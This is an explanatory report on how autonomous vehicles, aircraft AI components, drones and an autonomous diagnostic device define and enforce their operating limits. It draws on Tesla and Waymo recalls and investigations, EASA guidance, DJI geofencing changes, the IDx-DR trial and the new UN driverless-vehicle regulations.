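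None of these figures gives a crash rate. Tesla mostly learns of a crash only if an airbag or a similar device has gone off, and in 2021 airbags went off in 18% of the crashes reported to US police. NHTSA therefore relied on the circumstances of the crashes and a comparison with other companies' systems. It called Tesla an outlier for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that drivers could use very widely. Autopilot also switched off its steering function when the driver tried to adjust the steering, while the other systems NHTSA tested paused and then resumed. NHTSA thought Autopilot's response discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving.

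### A recall and a second inquiry

In December 2023 Tesla recalled every car with any version of Autopilot (recall 23V838). It conceded that in certain circumstances Autopilot's controls might be insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. The remedy was a software update that added more prominent warnings and extra checks on the driver, including some for use away from controlled-access highways. Drivers could still use Autopilot away from those highways, so the update tightened supervision but did not make the car enforce the limit in the manual.

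NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 because of the recall. It had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse seemed to have played a part. On the same day, as Teslarati reported, it opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked, citing crashes of updated cars and the results of its own preliminary tests. It also questioned why part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and why a driver could easily reverse it.

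### The Benavides verdict

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing next to the SUV, and Benavides Leon died. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible, and the award against Tesla came to $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

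The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked three features:

- a geofence, which is a boundary in software that would have stopped Autopilot from working at that location,
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention,
- automatic braking for hazards outside the lane.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, replies that none of these was customary in 2019. It adds that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that automatic braking for hazards outside the lane would also have made cars brake for hazards that did not exist.

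Geofencing was uncommon then, but it was on the market. In 2017, General Motors had introduced Super Cruise, a driver-assistance system that worked only on mapped motorways and used a camera to check where the driver was looking. Under the Florida statute that the brief quotes, courts judge a design by the state of the art at the time of manufacture, and a feature can be state of the art before it is customary. It is harder to establish what a geofence would have changed in this case, because if Autopilot had not worked on that road, McGee might have left the phone on the floor or might have reached for it anyway.

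The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In November, Tesla told the appeals court that the driver's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs answered that Tesla misled the driver about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending at the time of these reports.

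Tesla says, in this case and in its answer to the NTSB, that the supervising driver is responsible. McGee was plainly at fault, but a driver's fault doesn't settle whether the design was adequate, especially if the manufacturer could foresee the fault and another manufacturer had already found a way to make it less likely.

### Systems that work only on mapped roads

Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise allow hands-free driving only on roads that the manufacturer has mapped or approved. The car checks its position against the map and does not offer the hands-free mode anywhere else. The manufacturer can therefore exclude roads with crossing traffic, even if the driver considers them suitable. This is the easiest kind of limit to enforce, because a car with satellite positioning and a current map can identify the road it is on far more reliably than it can measure rain.

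A system can still fail on roads inside its geofence. In early 2024, Ford Mustang Mach-Es with BlueCruise engaged hit stationary vehicles at night on motorways in San Antonio and Philadelphia, and people died in both crashes. Driving on a motorway at night was within the system's limits, but neither the system nor the driver avoided the stopped vehicles. No published crash rates show how much a geofence reduces overall risk. The strongest argument for a geofence is that it prevents a known kind of crash with few drawbacks.

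### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system and also works on city streets. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar from its cars and rely on cameras alone. It introduced a degradation detection system, a runtime monitor meant to detect when visibility through the cameras is no longer good enough and warn the driver.

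NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) summarises an investigation of this monitor that began in October 2024. By March 2026 NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. In some, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since developed an update, but by its own analysis the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects there were more such crashes, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a consistent search for them.

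In March NHTSA moved the case to a more detailed stage that covers an estimated 3.2 million cars. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla which visibility conditions the system cannot recognise at all, and how long it takes to recognise the others and warn the driver. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Finally, it asks whether Tesla's changes to reduce false detections and needless braking made the system miss more real cases, a trade-off that any alarm threshold involves.

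The letter also quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, who wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and the company, which wrote that the system "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions". A footnote on Tesla's website says that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. A driver who believes the first two statements has no reason to switch the system off in fog. That leaves only the monitor to enforce the limit, and if it misses the fog, the driver may not realise that the car has gone past a limit.

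The investigation was still open in August 2026, when NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to complete eight of its answers.

### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross but continued at reduced speed. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reported that the flood swept the car into Salado Creek.

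The flood was foreseeable, since two flash flood warnings were in effect in the area that day, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. The main problem was the car's response. It had registered the water and its possible danger, but it responded by slowing down, which is right for a shallow puddle but doesn't keep a car from floating away in deep water.

Waymo restricted its operations the same day, and four days later its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. According to the report, the defect is that a car on a higher-speed road may slow but not stop when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable. The report does not explain why the software responded this way on those roads.

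As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and altered the maps to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. The company owns all the cars, so it could apply the limits to them at once. But the changes did not affect what a car would do if it still reached floodwater. Waymo was still developing the final remedy, and NHTSA (2026) told it to file an amended report describing it.

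The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* quotes Waymo as having identified "an area of improvement" specific to higher-speed roads. Incidents in floodwater in Atlanta the next month, on 20 May, suggested that the problem was wider. AccuWeather describes one car that stalled on North Avenue with water almost up to its headlights, and another that drove a newspaper reporter through flooded streets several times before leaving her stranded. Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities. If the Atlanta streets did not count as higher-speed roads, the interim limits may not have covered them.

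### Five stranded cars in San Francisco

San Francisco had the same problem on 18 November 2026. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that 58.7 millimetres of rain fell on the city centre, the most for that date since 1918 and nearly as much as the city usually gets in all of November. Waymo had monitored the forecast and reduced the number of cars on the road, but cars were already in trouble by the time it suspended the service at about 11 a.m.

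One Waymo robotaxi was blocking traffic at a flooded intersection by the Panhandle, a San Francisco park, and another was disabled on Bayshore Boulevard, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. The mayor counted at least five such cars. A passenger told the San Francisco Chronicle that her car had stopped at a flooded intersection and that company staff, working remotely, needed half an hour to get it into the right-hand lane. Service resumed the next day.

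Some of these cars may have stalled, and others may have stopped because they detected water. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes them as seemingly "unable (or unwilling)" to drive through it, and mentions a video in which other traffic had to go round one. If that car stopped on purpose, it made the opposite error to the one in San Antonio. The result by Wan and colleagues implies that a car that cannot measure depth has to risk one error or the other.

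When more storms were on the way, Waymo stopped its service in the San Francisco Bay Area at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, after several days of talks with the city. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that the company planned to resume gradually as the weather improved. Stopping the whole service is a cautious limit and easy to enforce, but it also takes the cars off streets that never flood. People at the company set this limit using a forecast, so the cars did not have to recognise anything.

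### What Waymo's declared domain includes

The San Francisco cars seem to have stayed within their published ODD. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with a California regulator, sets out the ODD that the DMV approved in November 2025. This ODD includes all road types, all speed limits, all times of day, and "all rain, fog, and other conditions". The only weather it excludes is widespread snow or ice on the road. It does not mention floods, so if we read it as a permissive ODD, it includes flooded streets in the service area.

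The filing also lets Waymo adjust its "operating parameters" at any time, for instance by keeping its cars off certain roads or stopping in certain weather. Waymo therefore has both an ODD, which is public, wide and slow to change, and a set of operating parameters, which are narrower and can change within hours. The limits that mattered in the floods were operating parameters, which outsiders usually learn about only from a recall report or a notice in the app.

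A company that declares wide limits has more to prove, because it has undertaken to handle everything inside them. But wide limits also make ODD exits rare by definition. A regulator who counted only the times Waymo cars left their declared ODD would have missed the stranded cars in San Francisco.

It remains unclear whether the car in San Antonio went past its limits. The California filing does not apply in Texas, and the recall report refers only to an "approved scope of operation" that Waymo later narrowed. The road was evidently within that scope at the time of the flood.

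### Closed motorway lanes

On two days in April 2026, a total of six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and entered motorway construction zones. The works were planned in advance. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that the cars did not recognise the signs. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how the cars detect and respond to closures.

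On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into construction lanes. According to the report, the software had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. These faults need different repairs, because better recognition would not help a car that recognises the cones but gives priority to avoiding something else, such as a vehicle alongside. The public report does not give the number of cars affected by each fault.

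Waymo stopped motorway service again, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to improve the cars' recognition and priorities. It also made a car slow down if it detected that it might be in a construction zone, which is useful even when recognition is uncertain. Waymo also arranged more remote help. Motorway trips resumed on 25 June, and all the driverless cars had the new software by 29 June.

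On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). The next day another Waymo car tried to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to hold it back. California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the construction-zone incident had involved no collisions or injuries, and it also suspended freeway trips in its other cities.

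CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV will lift the restriction only when Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo had twice imposed a similar limit on itself, and lifted it each time after judging that the problem was under control.

### School buses

US drivers must normally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the cause in unusual detail.

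Waymo designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This caused no such trouble until a software release on 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was obstructing the bus and moved off to make room. Each rule was sensible on its own and the change to the predictions was unrelated to stop arms, but the combination was dangerous.

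The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed the bus. Waymo found the cause in October and installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. The cars had received 12 citations by then but had hit nobody. The recall of 3,067 vehicles followed in December.

Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Tekedra Mawakana, one of Waymo's two chief executives, called a September case of this kind an "edge case". But stopped school buses are common in American towns, and Waymo had specifically designed for them. The way the new predictions would interact with an old rule may have been hard to foresee, but a test in which a car had to wait behind a bus for as long as its stop arm stayed out might have revealed it before the release.

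### Sorting the failures

The table sorts the cases by what failed and by whether the car was outside its declared ODD.

| Case | What failed | Outside the declared ODD? |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot on highways with crossing traffic | Tesla stated a limit, but the car did not enforce it | Yes, on the NTSB's view; Tesla says that ODD limits do not apply |
| Autopilot in Key Largo | Disputed: an unenforced limit, or a driver who overrode the system | Disputed in the same way |
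| FSD in poor visibility | The car did not detect the condition, or detected it too late | Unclear, because Tesla publicly denies that specific conditions limit FSD |
| Waymo in San Antonio | The car detected the water but responded wrongly | Unsettled |
| Waymo in Atlanta | Unsettled: detection, response or the limits themselves | Unsettled |
| Waymo in the San Francisco flood | Unsettled: the response to water, or a pause that came too late | No |
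| Waymo in Phoenix construction zones | The cars did not recognise the signs | Unsettled |
| Waymo in Bay Area construction zones | The cars did not recognise the zone, gave it the wrong priority, or both | No, since the ODD included freeways and did not exclude roadworks |
| Waymo and school buses | The cars detected the bus but responded wrongly | No apparent exit |

Several cases could go under more than one cause. On the fatal Autopilot trips, the cars should have blocked Autopilot on those roads, and they also failed to brake for lorries. In San Antonio, the car responded wrongly, but Waymo had also set no limit to keep it off the road during a flash flood warning. Waymo's first fix addressed the missing limit, probably because that was faster than correcting the car's response.

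None of these cases clearly involved a situation that nobody had foreseen. Rain, glare, floods, roadworks, crossing lorries and school buses are all familiar, and most of them appear in the published lists of ODD attributes. Outsiders can judge only whether a hazard was foreseeable, because neither company has published the hazard analyses that would show whether its designers considered it and what they concluded.

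The public record is also a biased sample. These failures came to light because someone died, filmed a car, gave it a ticket or had to file a report. Stranger events may have ended harmlessly without anyone, even the company, noticing. The cases are therefore good evidence that cars still fail at well-known limits, but a poor guide to how often they meet situations nobody anticipated.

Fixes have not always prevented further failures. After the Autopilot recall, NHTSA found further crashes involving updated cars. Waymo's cars entered floodwater again a month after the company introduced new weather limits, and entered a closed motorway lane again about four months after it introduced new software. Each fix targeted the circumstances of the failures that had prompted it, but the next failure happened on another kind of street or at another arrangement of cones.

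## How do aircraft, drones and medical devices enforce their limits?

Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that no standard method exists for assessing a "generic" vehicle across all domains. An aircraft therefore already has stated operating conditions when engineers add a machine-learning component, and the component may not work in all of them.

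### Separate limits for an aircraft system and its learned component

In a March 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for two sets of limits. One covers the conditions for which engineers designed the whole AI-based system. The other covers the "AI/ML constituent", the part that contains the learned model.

EASA's terms are easy to confuse with those used for cars. EASA uses "operational design domain" (ODD) only for the component's limits and calls the system's limits the "operational domain", a term Shakeri uses for everything a vehicle can meet in the world. This section uses "the system's limits" and "the component's ODD" instead.

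Like the robotaxi's pedestrian detector, the component needs its own, more detailed ODD. A vision model's ODD might add image brightness and blur from camera vibration. EASA asks developers to define these parameters and trace each one to the matching system parameter, where there is one.

The component's boundary need not match the system's. The component's range can be narrower, for instance if the model performs too poorly in the worst weather the system may operate in. In exceptional cases it can be wider, because a wider range can improve the model's performance. Some of the component's parameters, such as blur, may have no counterpart among the system's parameters.

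Suppose a camera and a learned model help an aircraft land. The system may operate in visibility of at least 3 kilometres, at approach angles of 2.5 to 3.5 degrees and in crosswinds up to 20 knots. The component's ODD requires visibility of at least 5 kilometres and an image that is not overexposed, but allows approach angles of 2 to 5 degrees. These figures are invented. In each row below, all other conditions are normal.

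| Situation | System within its limits | Component within its ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility of 4 km | Yes | No |
| Low sun overexposes the picture | Yes | No |
| Approach angle of 4.5 degrees | No | Yes |
| Crosswind of 25 knots | No | Yes |

The aircraft needs to monitor both the component and the system's limits, because checking only the component would miss the last two situations and checking only the limits would miss the first two. The aircraft is allowed to be in the first two situations but can't rely on the component there, so it also needs another way to land, such as radio guidance or a pilot who can see the runway.

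*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) argues that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to get from one set of limits to the other. EASA expects developers to work iteratively, and suggests that they might stop refining the ODD once the model meets certain performance requirements. This is practical, but it lets a developer improve the model's results by removing difficult conditions from its ODD. The aircraft will still encounter those conditions if the system's limits include them. EASA's safeguard is a review by experts in both the system and the component, who check that the parameters, their ranges and the relations between them are correct and complete.

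### What the aircraft has to monitor

EASA wants the system to check that the component's inputs are within its ODD, that its outputs stay within expected performance, and that its confidence in those outputs is high enough. The component's requirements must also cover detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

The check on inputs has two parts, range and distribution. Suppose fog is within the ODD and appears in 5% of the training pictures. If the aircraft moves to an airport where 20% of landings are in fog, every picture may still be within range, but the distribution has changed, and the model's average accuracy may fall. A single picture cannot reveal this. Even ten landings are too few, because two or more of them would be foggy about 9% of the time at the old rate. Twenty foggy landings in a hundred would be good evidence of a change, because that many would be almost impossible at the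 old rate.

Developers therefore need records from many flights. EASA asks for recordings detailed enough to detect deviations from expected behaviour and to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs around them. These recordings could reveal ODD exits that the monitor missed and that a log of alarms would therefore omit. An airborne system also needs memory that survives a crash, for use in accident investigations.

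The monitors may still miss a lot. In the runway-detection experiment described earlier, three of them together caught only about half of the errors. For now, a pilot is there to catch some of the rest. The 2024 paper covers Level 1, where the system assists a human who makes the decisions, and Level 2, where the system may act by itself but the human oversees it and can override it at any time. (These are EASA's levels and do not correspond to SAE International's.)

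A draft that EASA released in June 2026 adds Level 3, or "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent during the operation (EASA, 2026). The comment period ended on 12 August. Neither paper is a binding rule, though an EASA proposal of November 2025 contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed questions for regulators to ask applicants, including who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation.

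### Geofencing

A drone can enforce a limit with much simpler equipment. Its geofence works like those on cars, except that the map marks where it may not fly. If the map marks a zone Z, the whole specification is

position ∉ Z,

which means that the drone must be outside the zone.

DJI, the Chinese company that leads the drone market, introduced its geofencing system in 2013. Fortune (2015) described a version that warned the user near a restricted area and kept the drone from entering it. Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories* adds that the drones would not take off inside a restricted zone and that they slowed down and hovered near the edge of one.

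The drone has to start slowing before it reaches the line. At 15 metres per second (v), with braking of 5 metres per second squared (b), it needs v²/2b = 15²/10 = 22.5 metres to stop. If its position could be wrong by 5 metres, it should start braking at least 27.5 metres away, and earlier in a strong tailwind. These calculations are easier than those for a car in the rain.

The weak point of a geofence is its map, which can include fixed sites such as airports but may miss airspace that an authority closes at short notice, such as around a wildfire or a stadium. By 2015 DJI was working with Airmap, a supplier of airspace data, to add such temporary restrictions. A geofence can enforce them only if the drone receives the new data before it flies.

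### DJI replaces the fence with a warning

On 13 January 2025 DJI began replacing the locked no-fly zones in most of its consumer and professional drones in the United States with "Enhanced Warning Zones", based on data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator (DJI, 2025). The app now alerts the pilot near controlled airspace, but the pilot can ignore the alert. DJI had begun making similar changes in Britain and several EU countries in January 2024.

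The company's main reason was that regulators hold the operator responsible for where a drone flies. The FAA confirmed to Popular Science that it does not require manufacturers to install geofencing. In a second statement, DJI gave two practical reasons. Its zones around airports followed international templates that did not always match the FAA's data, so pilots were unsure where they could fly. Pilots who had instant permission from the FAA's automated system also had to apply to DJI and wait for a person to unlock the drone, and DJI said such delays were unacceptable for public safety agencies doing lifesaving work.

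The old system enforced a limit by preventing the drone from taking off, though DJI also wrote that it had always been "an educational - not an enforcement - tool". The new system leaves enforcement to the pilot.

Brendan Schulman, a former head of policy at DJI, objected that there was "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. He was most concerned about pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. DJI replied that the European changes had produced no evidence of increased risk. It published no figures with that statement, and the press reports of Schulman's remarks quote none, so outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement.

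Another dispute is over what replaces the geofence. DJI pointed to Remote ID, a signal that lets the authorities identify a drone and locate its pilot but does not keep the drone out of restricted areas. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted areas* (2025) noted that drones under 250 grams, which the old system had kept out of those areas, can fly without Remote ID. A commentator in Commercial UAV News predicted more incidents and doubted that owners of older drones would comply with the Remote ID rule.

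A drone hit a firefighting plane over Los Angeles on 9 January 2025, four days before DJI's update, though people sometimes connect the two. Peter Akemann had launched the drone from the roof of a car park to look at the Palisades fire. Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025) reports that he flew it about a mile and a half and lost sight of it before it hit the plane. The collision made a hole of about 3 by 6 inches in the wing, and the plane was out of service for four days. Akemann pleaded guilty and received two weeks in prison, a $9,500 fine and an order to pay $147,000 in restitution.

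The FAA had temporarily closed the airspace to drones. According to Courthouse News (2025), Akemann's lawyers said he had relied on DJI's geofencing and that it had failed. If that is right, the crash shows the danger of relying on a geofence that may lack the latest restriction. It is not evidence about the effect of removing geofences.

Since then, regulators have continued to rely on the operator. In May 2026 the FAA proposed letting sites in sixteen sectors, such as power and water treatment, apply for restrictions on nearby drone flights (FAA, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New Rule*, 2026). If a drone flew in, the site's operator would call the police and Remote ID would help locate the pilot, but the drone itself would not have to refuse to enter. The pilot could face fines or criminal charges (FAA, 2026).

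In the EU, DJI drones with an official class marking have used only the official national maps since January 2026. The old data had sometimes prevented take-off where the law allowed it, according to benchmark.pl's *Drony DJI z nową funkcją w Europie. Współpraca z EASA*. In May 2026, the drone news site DroneXL (2026) still described DJI's US zones as advisory. None of this shows whether more drones now enter restricted airspace.

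### Intended use as a medical operating domain

The closest thing to an ODD in medicine is a device's intended use, the purpose the manufacturer offers it for. The indications for use also specify the disease and the patients the device is meant for. As with an ODD, the manufacturer has to show that the device works within these limits. US law generally allows doctors to use an approved device outside these limits, so they restrict the manufacturer more than the user.

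An autonomous diagnostic system gives a result without a specialist to interpret it. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first one, IDx-DR, which checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Digital Diagnostics now sells it as LumineticsCore. Clinic staff photograph each eye, and the software checks whether the pictures are good enough. If they are not, the staff retake them, using drops to widen the patient's pupils if necessary. If the pictures are still too poor, the software gives no diagnosis. Otherwise, it reports either that the patient needs to see a specialist or that the test is negative and the patient should return in a year.

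Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and colleagues published the trial on which the authorisation was based in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary-care sites. The staff operating the system had no experience photographing retinas and received a few hours of training. For comparison, professional photographers took more extensive images, which an independent reading centre graded.

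The reading centre reached a diagnosis for 852 participants. Of these, the software gave a result for 819, or 96.1%.

| Reading centre's diagnosis | Software positive | Software negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| No more than mild retinopathy | 65 | 556 | 621 |
| Total | 238 | 581 | 819 |

The software found 87% of the patients with the disease and cleared 90% of those without it. Adjusted for the deliberate recruitment of high-risk patients, the figures were 87.2% and 90.7%. Of the 581 patients with a negative result, 25 (4%) had the disease.

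These accuracy figures leave out the 33 patients for whom the software gave no result, so they mean little without the 96.1% of patients who did get one. A system that gave no result for any difficult picture could be nearly perfect on the rest and still be of little use to a clinic. Checking how often the system gives a result would also be useful for an aircraft component whose developers had narrowed its ODD.

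Later systems balance the two errors differently. In a trial reported by Eli Ipp and colleagues in 2021, a competing product called EyeArt detected 95.5% of eyes with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 85.0% of the others. The trials had different participants, and the EyeArt figures count eyes instead of patients, so the results do not show which product is better.

### Exclusions the software cannot see

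IDx-DR has a limit on picture quality, and when the FDA authorised it, the agency also listed patients who should not have the test.

| Limit | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| Pictures of sufficient quality | The software |
| The approved model of camera | The clinic, when it installs the system |
| An adult with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy | Staff, from the patient's records |
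| No laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye | Staff, from records or by asking |
| No persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters | Staff, by asking |
| Not pregnant | Staff, by asking |

A pregnant patient's pictures may be sharp enough to pass the quality check. The exclusion matters because retinopathy can get worse quickly during pregnancy, so advice to return in a year may be wrong even if the diagnosis is correct. The manufacturer could add a form that blocks the test when someone ticks "pregnant". But the software would be checking only the answer on the form, so a patient who did not know she was pregnant would still get through.

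The device therefore works autonomously only after a person has decided that the patient is suitable. That person need not be an eye specialist, but has to ask the questions every time. A trial that admits only suitable patients cannot measure how often staff in a busy clinic forget to ask them.

### Comparing the three

| | How measurable is the limit? | Is it safe to refuse? | Who is left to catch an error? |
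|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft with a learned component | Position and attitude are easy; the condition of a picture is harder | Yes on the ground; in the air only if a pilot or another system can take over | The pilot at EASA's Levels 1 and 2; perhaps nobody on board at Level 3 |
| Geofenced drone | Very, with good positioning and a current map | Usually, since it can stay on the ground or hover until its battery runs low | The pilot, and the police afterwards |
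| Autonomous eye test | Picture quality is; medical history and symptoms are not | Yes, if the patient then sees a specialist | Staff before the test; after a negative result, perhaps nobody until the next one |

A manufacturer may not enforce a limit even when it is easy to measure. Of the three limits, the drone's is the easiest to measure, yet DJI stopped enforcing it. The company could stop because a human pilot was still legally responsible, and it had a reason to because blocking flights delayed its customers. A drone without a pilot would have nobody to read the warning, so the map that now triggers the warning would have to block the flight instead.

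The consequences of refusing matter at least as much. The eye test can reject a doubtful picture because the patient can go to a specialist instead. The patient then needs another visit, which some may never make, but is in no immediate danger. A vision component in an aircraft can also reject a picture, but the aircraft still has to land. Refusing is safe only if something else can guide the aircraft down in the same conditions that made the picture doubtful.

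A system may also fail to refuse when it should, and this error is hardest to catch in medicine. A pilot may notice that the runway is not where the display puts it, and other people can see a drone over an airport. But a patient who gets a false negative from an automated eye test goes home reassured, and no specialist has looked at the images. A robotaxi combines the difficulties of the aircraft and the eye test, because it may have to refuse to continue while it is moving, and no expert is on board to notice if it fails to do so.

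## What do laws require a vehicle to enforce?

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls them the first international rules for fully driverless systems. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that they have the same technical requirements but belong to different treaties. Under the 1958 treaty behind Regulation 185, an authority approves each type of vehicle and other participating countries recognise the approval. Under the 1998 treaty behind GTR 26, each country writes the requirements into its own law and may let manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

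Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a treaty notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) still calls it a draft. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months of the notice. It would then enter into force the same day, around the end of January 2027, except in countries that had objected or had said they would not apply it from that date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gives an expected start date about a month after the June vote, which conflicts with the notice.

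GTR 26 has no such waiting period, but it does not bind any carmaker until a country adopts it. Under the procedure described in NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party to the 1998 treaty should start the process of adopting some or all of it. A party that decides it cannot do so sends the forum a written explanation.

The official guidance on both documents is also unfinished. It can be adopted in March 2027 at the earliest, according to the *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum. Authorities may therefore have to apply Regulation 185 for some weeks without the guidance.

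### What the maker declares and the system detects

Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's account of the draft GTR, lists what the maker must describe in the ODD: geographic limits; road type, condition and speed limits; weather and lighting; and traffic and other road users. The maker must describe the weather its car can handle, but the draft contains no numerical performance requirements, so no UN figure sets the heaviest rain in which the car may drive itself.

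The description also leaves out how people drive. WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) corrected a sentence in the draft guidance because an ODD does not define traffic behaviour. Two cities could therefore have the same ODD even if drivers in one routinely jump red lights.

Under the draft, the system must "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance" of the driving task. This duty isn't limited to a list of objects and events, so it covers a wardrobe on the road even if the designers never thought of one. AUTOCRYPT also describes a broader standard. Inside its ODD, the system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver and prevent reasonably foreseeable and preventable deaths and injuries.

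The word "foreseeable" extends the duty beyond the declared limits, but not to everything. A maker that left floods out of its declared limits would have trouble arguing that they were unforeseeable. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US carmakers' group, objects that the draft creates an "infinite test space" because it gives no guidance on how many foreseeable scenarios are enough. This is a real burden, but a fixed number of scenarios would let makers ignore any hazard outside them.

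### What the system does at a limit

The new UN rules distinguish features that need a person ready to take over (ADSF-1) from features that do not (ADSF-2). If nobody responds to a takeover request from an ADSF-1 feature, the feature must bring the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition. UN Regulation 157 sets takeover times in seconds, whereas the new rules let the manufacturer decide the timing.

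Some details are still in dispute. Draft guidance suggested that ADSF-2 features could meet a lower standard when they stop. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed a correction, under which both ADSF-1 and ADSF-2 features must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules after an ODD exit. In September, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a road-safety group proposed an amendment (summarised by GlobalAutoRegs) that would require the vehicle to fall back by itself when an ADSF-1 feature has too little time for a safe handover. This could happen when a car detects a fog bank four seconds ahead.

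A British paper from the same month contains questions about what should happen after the vehicle has stopped, including whether the feature should stay switched off. It also lists three options for what an ADSF-2 feature should record after it leaves its ODD.

The draft was firmer about collisions. The Alliance quotes a provision that includes "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent". Such a rule would have forbidden the Cruise car in San Francisco from pulling over with a pedestrian underneath it. The Alliance objects that in many parts of the United States an agent may take a long time to arrive. A car stopped on a blind bend might then be safer somewhere else.

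### How an assessor tests this

The maker has to validate the system in simulation, on a test track and on real roads, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026). An authority then audits the maker's safety management system (its procedures for finding and controlling risks) and assesses its test environments and safety case. To assess the robotaxi's rain limit, for example, the authority could ask how the maker chose the threshold and whether simulated rain affects the sensors as much as real rain does. It could also test the car under sprinklers on a track, but the draft GTR makes such confirmatory tests optional for each country.

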